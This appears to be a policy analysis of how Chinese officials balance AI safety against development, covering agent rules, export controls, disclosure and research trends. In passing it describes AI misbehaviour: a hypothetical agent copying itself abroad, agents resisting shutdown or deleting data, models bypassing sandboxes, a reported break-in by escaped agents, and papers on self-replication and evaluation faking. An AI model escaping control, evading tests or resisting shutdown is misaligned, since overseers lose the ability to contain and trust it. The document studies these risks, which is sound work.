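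The Framework provides somewhat better evidence that ideas moved up from experts to leaders. Its drafters made preventing loss of control a governing principle in September 2025. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi is first known to have spoken specifically about losing control of AI ten months later, in his Shanghai speech. The wording in the third version therefore did not simply echo that speech, because the experts had already used the idea.

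### An institute that tests no models

The campaign's main result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. It represents China abroad and advises the government. Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and a second research centre under the industry ministry. Fu has said the government supports it, though its exact place in the bureaucracy is unclear.

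In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found few signs that the association would test models for dangerous abilities, as the British and American institutes do. They describe several features of its design that help to explain this:

- Its main job is diplomacy, which China can do without imposing safety requirements that might hold back its own developers.
- A network spares the government from choosing one winner among institutions that all wanted the role.
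- Several members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, already test models. Some of these tests look for answers that harm China's image and others for help with dangerous chemicals, and their quality is sometimes hard to judge.
- It appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year.

The association presented a strong text in Paris. The English version calls for thresholds that would trigger an early warning when an AI system might cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. The Chinese version mentions both kinds of risk (灾难性或生存性风险) but calls only for early warning (预警), without thresholds. The English version is a bigger commitment because a threshold would require its supporters to decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

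Still, the association is poor evidence that Chinese leaders fear a catastrophe. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, though the experts inside it seem sincerely worried. The association is close to a joint product in the earlier sense, because the state got a place at international meetings and the scientists got a platform that the state might not have given them for the sake of safety alone.

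Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the association convened the session at the July 2025 World AI Conference where companies updated their voluntary safety pledge of December 2024. The signatories, including five new ones, promised to assess more carefully how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

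### Where the concern appears in plans and rules

Since early 2025, officials have also mentioned severe AI risks in documents unrelated to the association. Very little of this binds developers yet.

| Text | Relevant content | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | AI security incidents, in a list with earthquakes and infectious diseases | Government bodies |
| TC260 guide to AI emergency response, September 2025 | Content, data and cyber incidents | Nobody; it is advisory |
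| Revised Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | State support for AI, with better risk monitoring and oversight | The state in general terms; no new duties for developers |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control", among other risks | Ministries, which have to carry it out |
| CAC official's warning, 1 September 2026 | Advanced models that break out of test environments | Nobody |
| National standard on agent safety, in draft | Safety of agents | Nobody yet; compulsory once in force |

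Zhang and colleagues take China's national emergency plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risk. They define a catastrophe as roughly dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. This definition is useful because people can prepare for such an event without believing in human extinction. But the emergency plan lists AI alongside network data security, and a data leak is not usually a catastrophe. AI's inclusion shows that officials want somebody to watch for AI incidents, but not how bad they expect those incidents to be.

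The TC260 guide is the most detailed attempt to prepare for an AI emergency. It follows the four phases that Chinese law uses for other emergencies: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Under the guide, companies should train a response team, hold drills, monitor what goes into and comes out of their models, and report serious incidents to regulators. An incident gets one of four grades, based on the importance of the services or data affected, the business losses and the harm to society.

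Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds no mention of loss of control in the guide and only brief mentions of cyberattacks that use AI. One example of a top-grade incident is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, which fits the sceptical reading. Concordia AI argues that the teams and reporting channels could still be used in a worse emergency.

That is only partly convincing. Suppose an agent copies itself to a rented server abroad and then does nothing. It has caused no business losses or visible harm, so the incident would probably get a low grade under the three criteria. The guide's containment methods include suspending the service and retraining the model, neither of which would affect the copy. A trained team in direct contact with the regulator would help, but the company would need a quite different plan.

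Early in 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data, and regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* says the episode made agent safety a national concern.

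The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two other agencies issued the agent policy on 8 May, officially to spread the use of agents. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official presents the policy as a way of carrying out the AI+ campaign, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. The same official lists 行为失控 (loss of control over behaviour) among the risks that come with an agent's autonomy and wide permissions, then repeats the usual formula of development and security together. Loss of control has thus entered a policy for promoting an industry.

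The policy sorts decisions into those that only the user may make, those that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. For instance, a purchasing agent might compare prices alone but need permission to pay. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, officials rely mostly on companies to assess themselves.

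CNA describes the policy's clause on detecting and blocking improper behaviour as a requirement for developers. The Chinese text that Sinocism published alongside a translation is weaker. The clause appears in a passage about improving tools for building agents, under the heading of foundations for development, and does not specify who must do what by when. Operational loss of control comes last in a list of risks that starts with data poisoning and privacy leaks, and officials mostly promise to "research" and "explore" remedies.

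The wording also leaves open how large a danger it covers. An agent that deletes a company's emails and one that resists being shut down are both out of control in an operational sense. The OpenClaw warnings were about the first kind of failure. Geopolitechs concludes that catastrophic risk is present in the policy but not central to it, which seems right.

The draft compulsory standard on agent safety would go much further than the policy, because companies would have to meet it. A 90-page TC260 report on agents, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, gives an early indication of what the drafters might require. It covers 11 threats, most of them everyday ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would be useful if a system were slipping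 out of control. Zhou Bowen, who proposed the "45-degree law", now leads a working group on AI safety standards, so at least one person with influence over such texts takes the larger risks seriously.

CNA reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real systems outside. That is a more dangerous situation than any described in the agent policy.

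That closely matches an intrusion in July, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into the American AI company Hugging Face, so the worry may have been as much about foreign models as Chinese ones. A regulator's speech doesn't impose duties on companies, but those that need the CAC's approval have reason to take it seriously.

### Whether the words are meant for foreigners

Sceptics can reply that talk of catastrophe commits China to nothing and pleases foreign audiences. Some of the evidence fits this view. The association launched in Paris with an English-only website, Xi spoke about loss of control at an international conference, and the Framework has an official English translation.

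State media also use the risk selectively. When the heads of American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Global Times dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". It argued in the same editorial that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, apparently treating that risk as a reason to include China but not to slow down.

Sheehan and Singer answer that the Framework is mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released the second version during China's cybersecurity week. At the UN General Assembly the following week, China instead promoted a plan for spreading AI. The first version had also led to a programme of domestic standards within months, which would be an unusual amount of work for a document meant mainly for diplomacy.

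Other domestic texts support this view. The emergency plan and the CAC's answers on agents were written for Chinese officials, companies and reporters. After the 2024 plenum, a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote in People's Daily that China needed research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large models controllable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* notes that state media wrote about AI "loss of control" after a leadership study session in early 2026. The restrictions on OpenClaw are even better evidence, because they stopped state bodies from using a popular tool and had no obvious foreign audience.

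This is enough to reject the claim that the language is meant only for foreign audiences, but it does not settle what officials mean by it. DigiChina doubts that Xi's speech or other policy signals show concern about alignment in safety researchers' sense of making a system pursue the aims people intend. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* interprets an official's use of the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a hint of concern about loss of control. This inference is weak because Sheehan found that leaders had used much the same words for years to mean China's sovereign control over technology.

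Even when the audience is domestic, a stated concern may not be sincere or carry much weight, because Chinese officials have their own reasons to repeat a phrase that the leadership has started to use. CAICT acknowledges loss of control but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority. Naming the risk in a plan also commits officials to little, so an official with a very low *w* in the earlier model could have written every one of these clauses.

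## Which aim gives way when safety and development conflict

Officials' priorities are clearest where safety and development conflict, because writing a rule that slows an industry they want to grow is harder for them than naming a risk in a plan. If the two aims really have equal weight, neither should give way every time.

Chinese regulators often publish a rule for comment before they issue it, which makes it possible to check which aim gave way. Comparing the draft with the final rule shows what regulators gave up, what they kept and who gained. But a regulator who expects companies to complain may write a strict draft just to have something to concede, and a rule can be softer than its draft and still be strict. The comparison also misses any risk that no regulator has tried to write a rule about.

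### Training data and the 2023 chatbot rules

Early Chinese chatbots were trained on a lot of text that Chinese censors would have blocked. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* explains that developers relied on open models such as Meta's Llama, which had been trained on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia. When officials drafted rules for generative AI in 2023, they proposed that all training data sources comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". The newspaper estimates that this would have set Chinese companies back by months, because they would have had to train new models without the wider internet.

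Officials never put that requirement into effect. According to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026), the final rules require lawful sources for data and models and forbid AI applications that infringe people's legitimate rights. The later content standard allows a small share of forbidden material in a source, as long as the developer then filters it.

Developers gained from this change, but they had to wait for it. CNA reports that Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules, and released several major products after the rules took effect in August 2023. The delay hurt them commercially because ChatGPT was already spreading abroad. Content security came ahead of development during those months, and the CAC afterwards kept its control over what chatbots may tell the public.

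The authorities may soon make a similar trade-off. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published 12 draft measures to make data easier to use in AI. *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (經濟通, 2026) reports that AI companies would still have to prevent output that endangers national security or departs from "mainstream values" (主流價值導向). But a company that had obeyed the law and taken reasonable precautions could cite this in its defence to reduce or escape liability. As in 2023, officials would loosen the rules on the data that goes into a model while keeping those on its output.

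### The Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law is a poor test of which aim gives way, because legislators did not have to choose between safety and development. They added Article 20, which covers AI, to the 2017 law. According to Concordia AI's summary, the state will support AI research and supply data and computing power. It will also improve ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight, and promote new ways of managing cybersecurity with tools such as AI.

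The article promises the industry support. It belongs to a chapter on what the state should do to support and promote cybersecurity, so, like the 2024 plenum clause, it imposes no duty that developers could violate.

A comprehensive AI law would be a much better test, since it could impose duties on every developer. Legal scholars have been proposing one since 2023:

| Proposal | Main safety provisions |
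|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, 2023 | Permits for the AI development activities on a "negative list"; a national AI office; human control |
| Scholars led by the China University of Political Science and Law, 2024 | Special attention to "critical AI"; penalties for non-compliance |
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, outline of a new version, 2026 | Duties to monitor and prevent catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures |
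| Nanjing University, 2026 | A list of banned uses and another of high-risk activities, with details left to later rules |

The most demanding idea was the first proposal's permit system. According to DigiChina, some developers would need permission for the development work itself, whereas the CAC's filing system applies when a company offers a service to the public. Regulators could therefore stop a dangerous model before it was built. The 2024 draft was friendlier to industry in at least one respect. Under the translation of Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, developers could train on copyrighted material in most cases, though the draft also set out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) lists that text as proposed but not enacted,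 and none of the other proposals has become law either.

The scholars have paid more attention to extreme risks over time. Concordia AI notes that both of the older groups wrote about them explicitly in early 2026. But the Nanjing draft is only 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each rival draft, because its drafters wanted a short "basic law" for ministries to fill in. In April 2026, the month the Nanjing draft came out, two articles in state media argued against legislating now. According to Concordia AI, one said that conditions were "not ripe". The objection was that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

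Government officials have since sounded keener on legislation. In May the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, named comprehensive legislation for the "sound development" of AI as a priority for 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the economic planning agency, gave more detail on 3 November. The agency is speeding up legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Wang said developers and operators must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

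In the same remarks, he offered companies transition periods, guidance, and sector-specific sandboxes where they could make and correct mistakes. Officials would review the rules regularly and change those that no longer fit. He also promised continued support for open AI development. A binding duty to disclose incidents would be a large gain for safety, but so far he has only described a plan, and much of it is meant to make compliance easier.

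Three years of proposals without a law have suited developers who wanted few general duties, but this doesn't prove that officials chose growth over safety. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told People's Daily Online that trying to write perfect rules early is unrealistic and "potentially stifling". A bad law could lock in the wrong tests. The lead drafters of the two older proposals have published an article in *Science* with staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Concordia AI reports that they want simpler rules, approve of China's exemptions for research and open-source releases, and recommend more caution with the most advanced models.

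In 2025, Geopolitechs described the CAC as reluctant to issue new binding rules and more inclined to work through TC260's advisory texts. That description was fair at the time but fits less well since April 2026, when the CAC and four other agencies issued binding rules on AI companions.

### AI companions and ethics committees

AI companions are chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. The CAC published draft rules for them in December 2025 and final rules on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI compared the two versions and found that some changes favoured safety and others favoured development.

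| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All human-like AI | Only services with continuous emotional interaction; tutoring and office tools are exempt |
| A user in danger, for example of suicide | A person must take over the conversation | The company must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Protection of minors | One "minor mode" | Several modes by age, with parental consent for users under 14 |
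| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | No complete ban | Complete ban |

The change to the suicide rule is the most serious loss of protection. Suppose an app has ten million daily users and one in ten thousand triggers the rule each day. The draft would have required trained people to handle 1,000 urgent conversations a day. The final rules allow software to respond, offer help and alert an emergency contact instead. This is far cheaper for the company, but it may be worse for a user whose emergency contact is the cause of the crisis.

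The regulators also made the text more welcoming to business. They changed the title of the second chapter from regulating services to promoting and regulating them, and added childcare to the uses they encourage. But they tightened the rules for minors, banning content that could lead children to imitate unsafe behaviour or feel extreme emotions, in addition to the changes in the table.

The final text eased companies' general duties but strengthened specific protections for children. Officials could accept both changes because the limits on minors affect only part of one market and do not slow the development of more capable models. Still, some companies lost customers they could have kept under the draft, and a government that always put growth first would not have added the ban.

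The rules on ethics review also became stricter in one respect when the industry ministry and nine other bodies finalised them on 2 April 2026. The draft required universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit". The final version drops this exception, so organisations cannot use a lack of resources as an excuse, though they may pay an outside centre to carry out the reviews. The committees must review AI projects before the work proceeds, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts.

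How much this will slow projects depends on standards that CAICT and another institute have yet to write. A committee could quickly approve every project, including dangerous ones, and still comply with the article.

### Jobs and social stability

Job losses bring officials' push for rapid adoption under the AI+ campaign into conflict with the Party's fear of the unrest that mass unemployment could bring. The second version of the Framework warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" a year before the State Council acted, in the translation quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

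The State Council's 18-point guidelines are an attempt to keep both policies. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, dates them to 24 October 2026, and the press covered them in early November. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, describes the measures that could slow companies down:

- Authorities should take a cautious approach to AI in labour-intensive industries and consider the scale and pace of its introduction.
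- Some AI projects need an assessment of job risks, if they could significantly affect employment and fall in areas where companies already need approval to operate.
- Companies that introduce AI on a large scale should consider an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers early and help them retrain or change jobs.

Other points serve both safety and development. Using AI first in jobs that are dangerous or that nobody wants raises output and prevents injuries, with few layoffs.

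No draft of these guidelines has been published, so they are best compared with AI+, the campaign they modify. AI+ and its adoption targets remain in place. But the State Council has now told local officials that a slower pace is acceptable in some industries, and a mayor who fears layoffs can cite this to a ministry that wants faster adoption.

Workers gain less than the list suggests. Companies need only "explore" the buffer period, and Colville points out that Chinese firms have often found ways around laws meant to protect jobs. He also describes a public row that shows why officials worry. Social media users threatened to boycott Lao Gan Ma, a popular chilli sauce brand, over a claim that AI inspection had cut its quality control staff from 600 to 48. The company denies the claim.

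### Export controls and open-weight models

Chinese developers have won users around the world by giving their models away, and the state has benefited too. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* credits this openness with helping to expand China's chip industry and carry Chinese technical standards to developing countries. But developers cannot recall a model once it is published, so each release means giving up control over the model in exchange for influence abroad.

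Officials began to discuss limits in June 2026. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that the ideas discussed went as far as barring public release.

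What the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October was much milder. They proposed to add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a Chinese law firm's analysis, counts six prohibited technologies and 17 restricted ones. The weights and other core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

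- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a public measure, such as performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

No Chinese model has reached the first threshold yet. ChinaTalk (2026) found that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, passed the second threshold.

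The two thresholds differ so much because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any given word. A common rule of thumb puts training operations at six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Take an invented model with two trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

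6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

This is less than a tenth of the first threshold, yet the model would need a licence because of its size. More models will reach that size soon. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

For a model that meets one of the conditions, the treatment depends on how it leaves China:

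| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the proposal |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an online connection to the developer's servers | No licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| As an open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Already public before the rules take effect | No licence |

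The ministry says the controls are for safety. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports its spokesperson's warning that non-state or malicious actors could attack power grids, defence companies or government systems with AI that writes and mutates malicious code. He said the controls would prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. In the same answer, he promised to encourage open source with an automatic licence that companies would receive almost as soon as they file (即报即出).

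The ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code fits the safety purpose, although it would not stop a Chinese company from building such a system. The rules for large models fit that purpose much less well. An open release, which gives the weights to everyone, including criminals, would get an automatic licence, while installing the same weights for a single foreign hospital could require an ordinary one.

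Safety is also one of the measures in the top-ten condition, so a model could need a licence because it was unusually safe. The proposal would also prohibit or restrict the export of some highly accurate deepfake detection tools, which other countries could use to protect themselves. These choices make more sense as protection for valuable or politically sensitive technology. Chinese analysts told state media much the same, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* gives "preventing the outflow of core technologies" as a purpose alongside national security.

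Open-source releases most likely get an easy route because officials care more about spreading Chinese models abroad than about preventing misuse or protecting trade secrets. Those two concerns can't explain it, since publishing a model's weights gives away both its dangerous abilities and its secrets. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* presents safety and development together, as the standard formula does, but the concession in the licensing terms favors development.

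The controls are not final. Comments closed on 15 November, and five days later Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described them as a proposal whose scope was unsettled. But one part has been binding since 16 October and requires companies to register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies to foreigners, or let a foreign owner take control of them.

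ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign owners with Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. The founders and investors presumably wanted the sale, so in that case state control of the technology took priority over commercial gain.

Registration has caused little visible trouble for open-source developers. A social media account run by the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed an open-source release and overseas licensing. This evidence covers only two companies, and the broadcaster had a reason to reassure readers.

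Colville also thinks the purpose is monitoring more than obstruction, but warns that nobody knows how automatic an "automatic licence" would be. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He adds that the ministries could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release. Thorbecke reaches a similar conclusion in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*. Open-source developers fared much better than they would have under the ideas of the summer, but the state gained information and a new means of stopping them.

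### The answer to American calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported slower development of the most advanced AI. A slowdown is the clearest case of conflict between safety and development, because it limits development on purpose rather than as a side effect.

Chinese officials and state media attacked the motives behind the proposal. A China Daily editorial quoted by CNA called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared the three companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

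The suspicion is understandable, because a pause agreed among American companies would have frozen an American lead, and the United States was already limiting China's access to chips. Even a government that cared deeply about catastrophic risk could have refused those terms, but it would have had reason to propose better ones, such as a joint limit with inspections on both sides. None of these replies contained such an offer, and they did not settle whether slower development would make AI safer.

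The tone became friendlier in October. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang Yi said China and the United States should guard against risks and cooperate on rules and standards. He spoke of keeping AI development under human control but did not suggest slowing it down.

CNA sees the 2023 wait for chatbot rules as evidence that China can delay AI when officials think governance hasn't kept up. That is true of public releases, but the wait doesn't show that China is willing to delay training more capable models. The Americans were talking about training, where a country that delays risks falling behind its competitors.

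### What developers have to disclose

The rules mainly cover services that reach the public and contain very little on what developers must disclose about a model's dangerous abilities. Developers have partly filled this gap with voluntary commitments. Seventeen companies signed the safety pledge of December 2024, and Concordia AI reports that 13 signed separate commitments on agents in February 2026. Because both are voluntary, outsiders can judge them only by what the companies publish.

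They publish little. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports the results:

| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

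SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it came from a specific test of a named model, such as a test for harmful answers, resistance to attack, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count a company's general statement that it had tested its model. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control together.

The 3.6% figure reflects only what companies published, and they may have run many tests in private. Some certainly did for the CAC's filing process, but those results go to the regulator. CAICT also publishes evaluations but does not name the companies, so customers cannot use them to choose between models.

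The count also gives every release equal weight. A developer that published full results for its main model and nothing for nine small variants would score 10%, even if nearly all its users chose the main model. The period starts in 2021, so the average may hide recent improvement. The study shows that Chinese disclosure is rare, but not how far it falls behind American practice, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

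The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, compares Chinese and American AI companies. Asia Financial reports that in the institute's December 2025 index, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received grades in the D range and none had a public safety framework. The best American companies received only a C. All the companies did very badly on plans for controlling systems more intelligent than people, so weak protection against the largest risks is not unique to China.

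The institute's reviewers also praised Chinese regulation. They thought that mandatory labels on AI content, mandatory incident reports and national standards gave Chinese firms a stronger basis for accountability on some points than Western firms have. This is compatible with the SemiAnalysis finding, because a Chinese developer can have many obligations to its regulator and still tell the public almost nothing.

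In October 2026, Moonshot went further than the law required. It removed data related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and published the effect. The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data. No outsider had verified the figures. The new model was still better at finding and exploiting flaws than its predecessor, and Colville puts it only a few points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important benchmark.

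Moonshot announced this eight days after the ministries proposed their export controls. It must have removed the data before training the model, so it was probably not reacting to the published draft, though it could have known about the talks that started in June. The company gave up some capability for safety but was still free to release the weights, and no rule required the next developer to do the same.

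### Which pattern fits best

The official formula passes the simplest test, because neither aim always gives way. Three cases count against the claim that China always puts growth first. Companies waited months for the chatbot rules, lost young customers for virtual partners, and could not complete the sale of Manus.

But equal weight doesn't explain which safety aims hold and which give way. The kind of harm does that much better:

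| Harm | What happens when prevention costs developers something |
|---|---|
| Forbidden political content | Officials ease the method but keep the limit on output |
| Harm to children | Officials accept the cost and sometimes raise it |
| Unemployment and unrest | Officials accept slower adoption in some industries, mostly through advice |
| Foreign control of Chinese technology | Officials block deals and require registration, with an easy route for open source |
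| Dangerous abilities of advanced models | Officials rely mostly on advice and voluntary promises |

Minimum safety requirements seem to vary by type of risk. Those for political content are strict, and companies must meet them before launch. The legal requirements for catastrophic risk are so weak that a developer can hardly fail to meet them.

In 2023, defenders of this approach could reasonably argue that Chinese models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, so strict duties would burden developers heavily and prevent little harm. That argument is much less convincing now that a Chinese open-weight model comes close to the leading American ones at hacking. It also doesn't explain why officials could move quickly on companion chatbots, which are no more advanced than other chatbots.

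Chinese officials have so far rarely had to choose between a costly safeguard against catastrophic risk and a powerful model, because they have proposed almost no binding safeguards of that kind. The compulsory standard on agent safety could be the first clear case, if officials publish a draft for comment and companies object to its cost.

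## Which safety research the policy encourages

Chinese officials have put few binding limits on dangerous AI abilities, but they can also reduce the danger by encouraging research. The joint-product argument gives a prediction about which research they will get. A funder that gives catastrophic risk a low weight will pay for safety work mainly when the work brings it something else as well:

| Research subject | What the funder gets for itself |
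|---|---|
| Content security | Output that follows the CAC's rules |
| Robustness (good behaviour under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) | Products that fail less often and filters that are harder to bypass |
| Hallucination | Answers that customers can rely on |
| Agent security | Agents that companies dare to use |
| Cyber defence | Protection for government and industry |
| Oversight of systems more capable than people | Very little until such systems exist |

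Chinese researchers will therefore probably produce a lot of work on the first five subjects and much less on oversight. A few papers on oversight wouldn't refute this prediction, because it is about proportions. It would look wrong if Chinese researchers studied oversight as much as agent security, or if the state funded a large oversight programme.

### How many papers China produces

Concordia AI tracks papers from Chinese institutions on "frontier AI safety", meaning research on the risks of the most advanced models. In *The State of AI Safety in China Spring 2024 Report* (2024), it counted nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, with a substantial share coming from 11 research groups. According to ZDNet Korea (2025), the 2025 edition, which covered May 2024 to June 2025, showed the monthly average rising from 11 to 26 within a year. In *Nathan Goes to China*, the American podcaster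 Labenz (2026) found 50 to 60 a month in Concordia AI's online database by the middle of 2026.

The average of 15 a month around the start of 2024 is inconsistent with the starting figure of 11 in the next report. The lower figure may be an average over a longer period, or Concordia AI may have changed what it counts. The growth is too large for either to explain, because output roughly doubled between the 2025 report and mid-2026 after more than doubling the year before.

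The choice of papers matters more for testing the prediction than the exact totals. A database of frontier safety papers covers research that should be scarce if the prediction is right, and presumably leaves out much of the research that should be plentiful, including most work on making chatbots obey the content rules and much ordinary work on accuracy and network security. Labenz puts the growth since 2023 at more than tenfold. That would fit the prediction if work on content filters had grown twentyfold, but would count against it if that work had not grown at all.

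Comparing China with the rest of the world is even harder. Labenz asked chatbots how many safety papers come out of the United States or the English-speaking countries, and got estimates from 50 a month to a few hundred. He offers these estimates only as a rough comparison, and they are too imprecise to show whether China's share of the field is rising. If the whole field has also been doubling every year, China has only kept pace, and Chinese policy isn't needed to explain the growth.

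### What the papers study

According to ZDNet Korea, Concordia AI's 2025 report noted active work on three subjects that Chinese researchers had barely touched before: aligning superhuman systems, detecting deception by AI, and interpretability. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also highlighted papers on "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems that are more capable than people to pursue the aims people intend. A funder that gives little weight to catastrophe would be predicted to neglect almost exactly this research, so the topics fit that prediction less well than one might expect.

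In its 2024 report, Concordia AI already noted growing work on tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

Labenz lists eight published papers from Chinese groups:

| Paper | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* | December 2024 | Whether models can copy themselves |
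| *Evaluation Faking* | May 2025 | Whether models act differently under test |
| *R²AI* | September 2025 | AI that resists and recovers from threats |
| *DeceptionBench* | October 2025 | Deception in realistic situations |
| *When Alignment Fails* | November 2025 | Attacks on models that control robots |
| *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* | March 2026 | Good behaviour that hides unaligned internals |
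| *SafeSeek* | March 2026 | Which internal parts produce safe behaviour |
| *STRONG-VLA* | April 2026 | A defence for models that control robots |

He chose these titles to show how closely Chinese research resembles American research, so they don't indicate how much of Chinese safety research covers each topic. They are enough to show that the research isn't all about censorship, since a content regulator has no use for a paper on self-replication.

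Half of the papers mainly demonstrate or measure a problem. That is useful, but a test that shows a model deceiving people doesn't provide a way to supervise it. The clearest remedy on the list is for robots. *STRONG-VLA* first trains a model to withstand distorted images and instructions, then trains it again on its task, and reports that the model keeps much of its resistance. A robot manufacturer would want that result regardless of its views on catastrophic AI risk.

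Researchers also move quickly when a product needs protection. Within a few months of the OpenClaw agent's spread through China in early 2026, a team from Tsinghua University and Ant Group published a security framework covering the agent's whole lifecycle, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute produced an auditing tool. Concordia AI reports that researchers from CAICT and two universities also disclosed a flaw and supplied a patch in that time. This is the kind of work to expect if the joint-product argument is right, because companies and government offices were already using the agent.

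Cyber research has both kinds of benefit. In late 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners released PACEbench, a test of whether models can attack networks with several computers, uncertain targets and working defences. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the seven models tested could exploit some single flaws, did much worse on complex networks, and never got past a real defence such as a web application firewall, which blocks malicious traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that current models posed no significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion was out of date by the following July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the test is still a sensible way to get early warning of the next increase in ability.

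### The AI-45° Law

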